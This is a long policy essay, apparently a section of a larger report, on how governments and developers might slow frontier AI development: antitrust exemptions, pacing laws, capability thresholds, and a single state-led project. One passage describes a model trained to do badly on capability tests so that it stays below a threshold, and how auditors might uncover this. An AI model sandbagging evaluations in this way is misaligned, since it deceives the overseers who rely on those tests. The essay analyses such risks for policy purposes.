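
Some argue that developers need more legal protection because uncertainty about antitrust law prevents useful cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety testing and information sharing even when the benefits are clear. A Lawfare essay makes the same point about a coordinated pause. It cites a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier do so "in a verifiable manner". If one company's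 decision to slow down depends on another's, the two will probably have to discuss it.

Altman, however, said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin giving the public confidence in its safety. He is right about evaluators and audits, which each company can adopt by itself, but it is less clear whether he is right about a general speed limit.

Opponents of an exemption worry that companies legally allowed to discuss how fast to develop could also use those talks to learn each other's plans for prices and products. They also worry that a limit set by today's leaders might favor them over newcomers that need to catch up. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

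The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, put a question to antitrust experts and quotes their answers without names in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). They were mostly less hostile, but few wanted an exemption. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that keep competitors out. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety within existing law. The most common view was that the agencies should issue guidance, or answer quickly when companies ask about a specific plan.

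A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which then states in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A letter is quicker than legislation and easier to change if the plan turns out badly. But it does not stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing. Courts may find the department's view persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. A waiver of the kind Amodei wants would have the same weakness if it came only from the executive branch, so it might not prevent another case like *Buist*.

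Only a statute could give reliable protection against private suits. Congress could protect an agreement if the companies publish it, a public authority approves it, and it expires after a fixed period unless the authority renews it. Discussions of prices and customers would stay illegal. Smaller developers should be able to object before the authority approves an agreement, because an exemption that protects only the four or five largest companies would confirm Ferguson's suspicion.

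The Defense Production Act already contains something similar, an antitrust defence for companies that enter voluntary agreements sponsored by the government to meet a threat to national defence. A pacing agreement might qualify, but only if the administration were willing to sponsor it. In September Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware, so his officials are unlikely to sponsor an agreement based on that danger.

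Without a statute, developers' safest course is to make commitments individually. Anthropic could announce that it will not train a model beyond a stated level of capability until its evaluators are satisfied with its safeguards, and that it will reconsider if a competitor passes that level. OpenAI could then decide for itself whether to adopt the same rule. A court might still infer an agreement if the companies had coordinated their announcements. They could reduce that risk by taking the plan to the Justice Department first and publishing its answer.

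## What could governments require of developers to slow the race?

A government can slow all developers with a common rule, whether or not they agree to it, and a company does not make an illegal agreement with its rivals by obeying a statute. But many of the rules under discussion, such as those requiring tests, audits and incident reports, make models safer without limiting the speed of development. A speed limit would control how soon a developer may build or deploy a more capable model.

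Safety rules alone can encourage developers to move faster. In Gan's model, this happens because the rules make each month saved less dangerous. Several proposals would let an agency block a model until its safeguards are adequate. This would slow a developer only if its safety work had fallen behind, so the effect would depend on how strict the agency's standard is.

### Laws in force or about to be

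The EU has the strongest powers so far. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must test such a model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. But a withdrawal applies only to the European market, and the developer could keep training its next model in the United States.

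California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing every half hour in the first half of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law makes a developer wait for approval, and Illinois' SB 315 doesn't limit the speed of development either.

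President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI apparently left testing voluntary. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to require tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Officials still delayed GPT-5.6 and took two Anthropic models out of use for weeks. The American government can therefore already hold back a finished model, but developers can't tell in advance what standard it will apply. No law in the United States or Europe limits how fast a developer may train a more capable model.

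### Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, is the most detailed proposal from a developer. It sets out five principles for a federal law on companies at or near the frontier. Much of the proposal concerns safety precautions rather than the pace of development. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test each model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and check how well its weights are protected against theft. Every frontier company would also have to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI already have.

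According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei thinks the government should be able to respond to the test results by blocking releases, training and internal use that "present an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei also wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

Two of the principles would limit the speed of development. One is a waiting period before a new model may help build the next. The other would have an agency set capability thresholds, each with its own safety and security requirements, and stop companies from training or deploying a model that passed a threshold without meeting them. The agency could act even if the model posed no imminent danger, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed account. Amodei suggests giving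 this role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already tests models. He prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power. A cap holds back all developers, however careful, while thresholds let those with better safeguards move ahead.

The effect of these requirements depends on how well they are written. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't know how to write a rule that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy.

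Some critics want a ban instead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). The bill would limit how capable AI can become rather than how fast it is developed. A regulator would still need to recognise a model too powerful to control before anyone finished building it, which is much the same problem as setting Amodei's thresholds.

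### What a 90-day wait would do

Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better successor without human involvement. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". The agency could extend the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

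To take invented figures, suppose a company needs six months to build a new model with help from its older models, but only four with help from its newest. If it has to wait three months before using the newest, it can do half the work with the older models in that time, then finish the other half with the newest in two months. The whole job takes five months instead of four. A 14-day wait would add about five days.

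If the newest model would let the company build its successor in half a month, the same three-month wait would stretch the job to three and a quarter months, six and a half times as long. The rule therefore slows development only slightly when AI is a modest help to researchers, but a great deal when self-improvement is very fast, which is when Amodei most wants people to have time to study each model. A 90-day wait also limits a chain of models, each helping to build the next, to at most about four links a year.

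Under this wording, a company could avoid the wait entirely by making ten small improvements, none of them "significant". To prevent this, the law would have to require that each model be compared with the last one that completed its waiting period. The exemption for safety work is harder to police, because research on making a model follow instructions may also make the model better at research.

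### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with perplexity

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose evolving limits on how smart AI may become relative to people, and want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Their proposal goes further than Amodei's plan in one respect, since it would restrict even a perfectly aligned AI if people could no longer understand it.

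OpenAI thinks the most promising measure for such thresholds is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. A language model predicts a text one token at a time, and perplexity measures how well it does so. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/*N*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. If that probability rises to one third, its perplexity falls to 3. A perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes fairly smoothly during pretraining, so a regulator could see a model approaching a threshold before the developer finished training it.

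The score, however, depends on how a model divides up the text. If two models both give a sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096, but one divides it into six tokens and the other into three, the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second has a perplexity of 16, even though they predicted the sentence equally well. Regulators could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. They would also need to keep the test text secret, since a model trained on it will score too well.

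Correcting for what perplexity leaves out is much harder. Reinforcement learning, better tools or more time to reason can make a model far better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. An average score can also hide a dangerous speciality, such as virology. And language models already predict text better than people do but aren't better at everything, so perplexity alone can't show how smart a model is "relative to people". A developer could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more dangerous.

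OpenAI would make monitorability the main test for passing the first threshold. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. The company says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, so a strict test might hold developers back quite soon. But the post gives no number for any threshold and doesn't say who would enforce one. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

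### Four options for American developers

AI Futures Project published a more concrete plan shortly after the employees' letter, with four options that all limit speed. It suggests that the government start with the simplest and work towards the most difficult, choosing only one of the two middle options.

| Option | Rule | How auditors would check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Temporary pause** | All computing power serves outside customers | Confirm that the company is training nothing |
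| **Computing shares** | At least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Inspect the company's workloads and make sure it publishes the research |
| **Older models only** | AI that helps with AI research must be at least nine months old | Examine what each model is doing |
| **Risk limit** | Each company stays below a set risk, such as 1% a month | Average the estimates of several outside assessors |

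The pause is a stopgap. A company could stockpile training data before the pause began, and its staff could still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

The computing shares would leave 5 percent for capability research. Gan's formula for arrival times suggests that if developers cut capability research from half their computing power to 5 percent, the takeoff period would grow from 18 months to 33. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as spending another 5 percent of computing power on capability research. With that assumption, the period would be about 28 months.

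Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since most projects involve both. AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of work done with their safety share. A company that used this share to improve its own models would then be funding improvements that every competitor could use. However, researchers might avoid testing their ideas on the company's best code, because publication would reveal that code. The plan would start with a safety share of about 5 percent, allow some redactions, and raise the share once the arrangement worked. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise, a friendly customer could generate training data for them.

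The rule on older models is similar to Amodei's wait, but stricter. Under this rule, a company would normally release a model to the public months before using it for AI research, which gives outsiders time to find its faults. AI Futures Project notes that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may be able to accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little.

A fixed share of computing power adds most of its extra time early on, when models are less dangerous. AI Futures Project would prefer that time later, so its ideal is a limit on risk itself. A company could then move quickly when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose a safer design even if it was less efficient. In the worked example from which Gan took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the limit reduces that chance to about 40 percent. If three companies each run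 a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42 percent. But if the limit also made the takeoff last 36 months, the same monthly risk would add up to 66 percent, so a monthly limit would also need a limit on total risk.

Even a 40 percent risk would be extraordinary for a regulator to permit, as AI Futures Project admits. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The risk estimates would also be subjective, and companies would press the assessors to lower them.

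A hostile government could abuse that subjectivity by claiming that a company it disliked was too risky. It would have more trouble singling out one company with a rule that everyone must use 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers. Amodei's blocking power has the same weakness. In another dispute like the one over Claude's military uses, the power to stop Anthropic's training would give the government a stronger threat than a supply-chain designation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a similar objection from Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder, that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials with the kill switch. Published standards and quick court review would reduce this danger, though the D.C. Circuit's deference to the Pentagon suggests that judges may not examine officials' claims closely when national security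 is cited.

### Who the rules would favour

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks Anthropic wants regulation because it would hurt competitors. In October he said that a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objects that the bill defines a frontier model as one trained on 10²⁵ FLOPs, when the leading models now take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). More small companies would cross that threshold every year as computing gets cheaper.

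This objection is serious because compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small developer's budget. Suppose that tests, audits and paperwork cost each developer $10 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of what Anthropic was spending on computing in early 2026, about $18 billion a year, but it is a quarter of the budget of a start-up with $40 million a year.

Sacks adds that a start-up fine-tuning an open model above the line would presumably inherit all the duties, as quoted in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. Legislators could keep the law and fix both problems by setting the line at 10²⁶ FLOPs, as California and New York do, and exempting companies with little revenue. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training computation.

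A speed limit and a testing rule favour different companies. A 90-day wait for the most capable models doesn't delay a company whose models are weaker, and may help it catch up. Critics accuse Anthropic both of shutting out small rivals and of making stronger ones wait while it catches up. OhmyNews, for example, finds the timing of the essay suspicious because Google had just released Gemini 4, which some people rate above Claude. Each accusation could be right about a different part of the plan. A legislature can reduce suspicion by writing the threshold itself instead of adopting a company's draft.

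Raising a threshold for training computation exempts more models. Computation is also a crude guide to danger, because a small model can acquire much of a large one's skill by distillation. A law could use computation only to decide which developers must test their models, and use the test results to decide which models have to wait. Open models have to be tested before release. An American law also can't stop a foreign company from publishing an open model. Hot Air notes that a Chinese open model released in November came within a point of GPT-6 Astra on one index.

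Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. The European Union's new rules, which apply from 9 December, hold producers liable for defective software even without proof of negligence. Liability lets a developer choose its own speed, and gives it an incentive to prevent only the accidents it could afford to pay for. Amodei wants both liability and an approval system, and Mowshowitz quotes his view that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he is seeking a weak national rule to replace strict local ones.

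### Can anyone check?

Outsiders can verify little about Anthropic's own restraint. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for its next training run, and that Anthropic decides for itself when the delay ends. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences, so there probably was some delay. Outsiders have no comparable evidence that Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait.

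Embedded evaluators could examine both if they had enough access. Mowshowitz reports that developers have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A legal duty to grant that access would help. Evaluators also need to be independent. Hot Air argues that most people qualified to audit frontier developers belong to a movement close to Anthropic. Its claim that no other organisation could do the job is exaggerated, but a law should still forbid auditors to have financial ties to the companies they inspect or to those companies' rivals.

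ARI's proposal deals with part of this. Developers would choose accredited private verifiers, but the government would also examine them and assign audits. Every quarter, developers would confidentially report how far they had automated their own research. A speed limit on automated research would need this information, though the proposal itself does not limit speed.

Limits on large training runs are easier to verify than limits on how a company's engineers use its models. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and an auditor with access to the company's records would probably notice it. An engineer's request to a forbidden model for a research idea would be much harder to detect. A company might also train a model to do badly on capability tests to keep it below a threshold. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by training the model further on the tested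 tasks, to see whether hidden ability appears, and by using other AIs to search the company's research records for signs of cheating.

Inside the United States, the group expects embedded auditors, whistleblower protections and harsh penalties to be enough. It would also fund technical checks, such as secure chips that can confirm what program they ran, and cryptographic proofs that show a computation followed the rules without revealing its details. A company would find these hard to fake without tampering with its own data centres.

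### What waiting would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and anyone who agrees has to count the people who would die during a slowdown. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. On the very generous assumption that AI would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

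The AI Futures Project's forecasts imply a far larger reduction than that. But someone who puts the whole risk at half a percent would be right, on those numbers, to reject the delay. The comparison depends so heavily on a figure nobody can measure that it is unlikely to persuade either side.

The proposals also differ in what they restrict. Amodei's wait would let a company sell its new model to hospitals at once, as long as the company didn't use the model to develop its successor. The 70 percent rule would give customers more access to current models but make them wait for better ones. Only a block on release keeps a finished model from the public. Sacks is describing such a block when he predicts queues at a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). A law could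 set a deadline for each of the agency's decisions, but an understaffed agency might then reject or approve models without examining them.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress conclude that evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities. With that uncertainty, a government could easily choose the wrong speed limit. Fist and Khan recommend low-regret measures, which a government would be glad to have taken even if the danger turned out to be smaller than it feared.

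Better protection for model weights is a low-regret measure, because a stolen model is a loss however dangerous it is. Paying for government staff who can test models competently is another. A nine-month restriction on AI research is not low-regret, since it would waste a good deal if self-improvement were slow to arrive. But taking only low-regret measures may fail to slow the race until the evidence is clear, when there might be little time to pass a law. AI Futures Project proposes preparing early. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing would be good today, but all of them want to pilot a moderate version now. They would pace aggressively once a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030.

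Congress may not be able to pass more than that. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever the new Democratic majorities pass. A speed limit would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber, including the votes of many Republicans who doubt the danger. They would find it easier to vote for testing staff and secure weights, which are useful whether or not the danger is real.

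## Would a single state-led project end the race, and at what cost?

The U.S. government could merge American AI companies, or at least their most advanced work, into one project under its direction, instead of using speed limits and testing rules to restrain them while they compete. The developers would then have no domestic rivals. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But the commission wanted to win a race with China, and a project designed for that may do little to slow the race among American companies.

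### Who would be in charge

The proposal comes in four main forms, which differ in who controls the model and its uses.

Under nationalisation, the government would take over the leading developers. The president would appoint someone to run them, and officials would decide which models to train, who may use them and for what purposes.

In a government-directed consortium, the companies keep their owners but build one system together. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something like this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagines a joint venture between developers, cloud companies and the government, with the Pentagon treating the developers much as it treats Boeing. The government would keep military uses for itself, and the companies could sell civilian versions once the immediate danger had passed, as Boeing used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.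 Until then, the contract would determine who has the final say, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but neither side could easily find another partner.

A public developer would train its own frontier model while private companies carried on. The government would control that model and nothing else.

In an international project, several governments would own the model together and vote on its uses. Control would also depend on where the data centres were, since the host country could seize them. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, tentatively favours such a project. Only a version that included China would end the race between states.

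### Security, authority and time

Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could stop a determined Chinese effort to steal its model weights. He thinks adequate protection would require help from the intelligence agencies, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of the data centres. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier developers already, a claim outsiders can't check.

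He also argues that a system powerful enough to defeat any army should not answer to a chief executive. The American military could already seize power if it wanted to. The country restrains it with laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders, and nobody proposes to restrain it by giving several companies their own nuclear weapons. This is a strong reply to people who trust competition to keep each AI company harmless.

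A single project could also use part of its lead to work on safety, while separate companies would have to agree to do so, and their agreement might break competition law. Having fewer projects may also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If five companies each build a system with an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single project that builds one such system with the same care.

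Aschenbrenner presents all this mainly as a forecast. He expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not it is a good idea, and admits he isn't confident the government would run it competently. But if officials in Beijing read the forecast as a plan, their response can help make it come true.

### When a merger makes the race safer

The economic case for merging comes mostly from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among fewer companies makes AGI arrive later but more safely. If the market is so crowded that the companies expect to lose from AGI, both the delay and the extra safety help them. With fewer companies, AGI is beneficial on average, so delaying it is a loss, and merging improves welfare only if the gain in safety is larger than that loss.

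The pool of resources must also stay fixed. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, which in the economic model would bring AGI sooner. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress. A generously funded national project might therefore be both safer and faster than today's industry, leaving everyone outside it less time to prepare.

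An earlier model by one of the same economists is less favourable to merging. In Polborn (2025), danger arises once there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Merging five developers into two would therefore make matters worse, and only the last merger, from two to one, would remove the danger. An American merger would still leave China's developers. If China merged them too, the world would have two large projects, like the American and German bomb programmes of 1942 that Polborn uses to introduce the problem. The two models make different assumptions about what a competitor chooses, and nobody has tested either against real developers.

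According to UChicago Harris, a cautious public developer could help by reaching AGI first with a safer system, and its caution might encourage private companies to slow down. The first benefit requires the public developer to have a real chance of winning. Suppose three companies are equally likely to arrive first and each would run a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, while a public developer would run only a 10 percent risk.

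| | Public developer's chance of arriving first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No public developer | None | 50% |
| As fast as the companies | 25% | 40% |
| Much slower | 5% | 48% |
| Much slower, but the companies cut their own risk to 40% | 5% | 38.5% |

With these invented numbers, a careful but slow public developer achieves almost nothing unless it leads the companies to show restraint too. Economists disagree about whether it would. In Gan's model, rivals may respond to restraint by speeding up. A government that wanted a benefit that didn't depend on the companies' response would have to fund a project near the frontier. If the government then came under pressure to win, its project would add another competitor to the race.

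### Developer, user and regulator at once

A government that owned the only frontier project would have to judge its own work. The same president could want a model for a war, direct the people building it and appoint the officials who decide whether it is safe. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split those jobs in 1974, partly because critics thought the commission regulated too leniently.

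*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, examines the loss of outside checks under a single project. Rival developers have the skill to notice misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. Without them, it would probably be easier to give a model a secret loyalty to one person. A sole developer would also have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else weaker relative to it.

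Staff would also lose influence. A researcher who objects to a decision at OpenAI today can move to Anthropic, and more than a thousand employees of competing companies signed July's letter on pacing. In a single classified project, a researcher who resigned could not do the same work elsewhere and might go to prison for explaining why she left. The government could also use the model for purposes a supplier had refused to allow, because there would be no separate supplier.

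Aschenbrenner would answer that courts and Congress have restrained the government for centuries. They could do so partly because a government needs many people to carry out its orders, and a sufficiently capable AI would reduce that need. Hadshar and Davidson suggest rules that could help, such as limits on lobbying or a requirement to let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But competing companies have to sell their products to survive, while a sole project would sell its products only as long as the government kept that policy. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would stop a project from ignoring such rules once it was powerful enough.

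They conclude that one Western project is probably worse than several, but say the question is very uncertain and warn against confidence on either side. Their conclusion rests partly on their estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe on the largest scale. Someone who puts that chance at 50 percent might accept a much greater concentration of power to reduce it. They also think governments can regulate competing companies well enough to prevent the worst rushing, which looks harder after two years in which Congress passed no limit on the pace of AI development.

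Hadshar and Davidson also describe a middle option between one project and several. A central project would do only pretraining and safety tests, then share models nearly as capable as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Companies would no longer compete over pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, but would still compete on products. However, they could still race to improve the shared models through reinforcement learning, and the central project would still hold the strongest model.

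They argue that a single project is not inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both survive. The government can also protect several companies from spies, or require them to protect themselves, without owning any of them.

### How a rival state might respond

Merging American developers could lengthen the lead over China by pooling their computing power. In the Institute for Progress's comparison of the two countries, each doubling of computing power was worth about 3.25 months of lead. Merging three equal companies would give the project three times the computing power each had before, worth about five months, which it could use for safety work. But if three equal Chinese companies also merged, the gap would not change, and both countries would reach the dangerous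 stage sooner.

Hadshar and Davidson think China would probably speed up its AI development in response to a single state-led project, and would try harder to steal the model weights. They also think a government that had created a project to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause that project at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for a national project defeats itself. A state needs to be first only if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, the AI would have to improve abruptly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and be able to overcome an enemy's nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore have good reason to attack the data centres before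 the system was ready. Abrupt progress also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. If the project succeeded anyway, the few people in charge of it would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens.

Better security doesn't solve the first of these problems, because the rival has more reason to use force if it can't keep pace by stealing the work. A merged project may also be an easier target, because strict security tends to concentrate people and machines in fewer places.

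Katzke and Futerman think states would do better to agree not to build superintelligence. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, so a state would need only about 11 percent confidence that its rival will hold back, and inspections could provide that even if they were far from perfect.

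The result depends on the payoff of 2 assigned to building alone. If a state expected 8 instead, it would need to be 33 percent confident that its rival would hold back before it held back too. If it expected 12, it would build whatever its rival did, and the dilemma would become the prisoner's dilemma again. So the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about how good it would be to win. A president who trusts his engineers to control the system, and himself to use it well, will expect a high payoff from building alone and so will not see a trust dilemma.

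Later work has mostly extended this argument. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, and that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. None of these papers can show what Chinese leaders believe. If Beijing doesn't expect superintelligence soon, it has little reason to attack an American project or to sign a treaty against one.

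*The Manhattan Trap* also compares a race with mutual restraint, but private companies in the United States are already racing. If those companies came close to superintelligence, China would have much the same reason to stop them. Nationalisation could alarm a rival more, because the state would be publicly declaring that it meant to have the technology. But a government that ran the only project could stop it as soon as it signed a treaty, without first passing a law to bind its companies.

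### The four forms compared

The table compares each form with today's competing companies. Entries marked † rest on argument alone.

| | Speed | Security of the model | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nationalisation** | Slower with a fixed budget in one economic model, faster with enough new money | Tighter protection, but a more tempting target † | Greatest, with one government in control † |
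| **Consortium** | Similar to nationalisation if the companies stop competing inside it † | Similar, with more contractors to protect † | High, though owners and staff keep some influence † |
| **Public developer** | Slower if private companies copy its caution | No direct effect on private models † | Little change unless it wins † |
| **International project** | Slower if members close their own projects † | More governments to guard against inside it † | Shared among members, but great over everyone else † |

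The two unmarked entries come from theory, so they are hardly firmer than the rest. History provides some evidence on security, since Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project despite its strict secrecy. The last entry is a problem even for a well-designed international project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. The project's voting rules, written for a research body, would then determine how everyone was governed.

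### What Washington has done

The American government has worked more closely with AI developers since 2025 without merging them. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which brings companies, universities and national laboratories together to make scientific discoveries using government data (Beaumont, 2025, *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*). The Department of Energy is to provide a secure platform with computing power, scientific data and tools for automated experiments (Morrison Foerster, *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*). The project is public, but its purpose is to use AI for science, and the companies keep their own frontier models.

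Military policy has favoured using several suppliers, and the Pentagon has eight for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A presidential memorandum in June gave security agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt models from multiple vendors, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. A buyer that wants alternatives has a reason to keep the companies separate. But an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the memorandum as building state capacity in AI and predicts that it will affect international competition, so Chinese observers may respond to steps that fall far short of merging the companies.

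The idea closest to public ownership came from Trump the same month, when he said his team would "look into" giving the public a stake in AI companies. Officials had reportedly held preliminary talks about the government buying shares, according to R&D World. A minority stake would not let the government direct training, but it could make the government a less impartial regulator. For example, if the government owned a tenth of a company worth $900 billion, and a strict safety test lowered the company's value by 5 percent, the Treasury would lose $4.5 billion on paper.

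On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It will coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government's role should be. It will also examine how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

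The force is neither a research laboratory nor a conventional regulator, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out. Its announced mandate does not let it train a model, pool the companies' chips or order them to merge. So it is not yet a step toward a single project, though its report could recommend one. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests that a project based on his advice would aim to win rather than to slow down.

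The Super Intelligence Force already brings together some of the roles that a single project would combine. Emil Michael buys AI for the Pentagon and led its dispute with Anthropic. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law against the same companies. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who runs the AI talks with China, are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Pentagon and the civilian agencies have contradicted one another over Claude. Officials who coordinate purchases, enforcement and diplomacy can avoid such conflicts, but they could also combine their pressure on a company that refused a contract term.

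A clearer sign of a state-led project would be a request to Congress for money to train a frontier model, or an order moving the companies' leading researchers to a secure government site. The administration could try to force the companies to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do with Anthropic in February, but Congress would still have to fund a project costing trillions.
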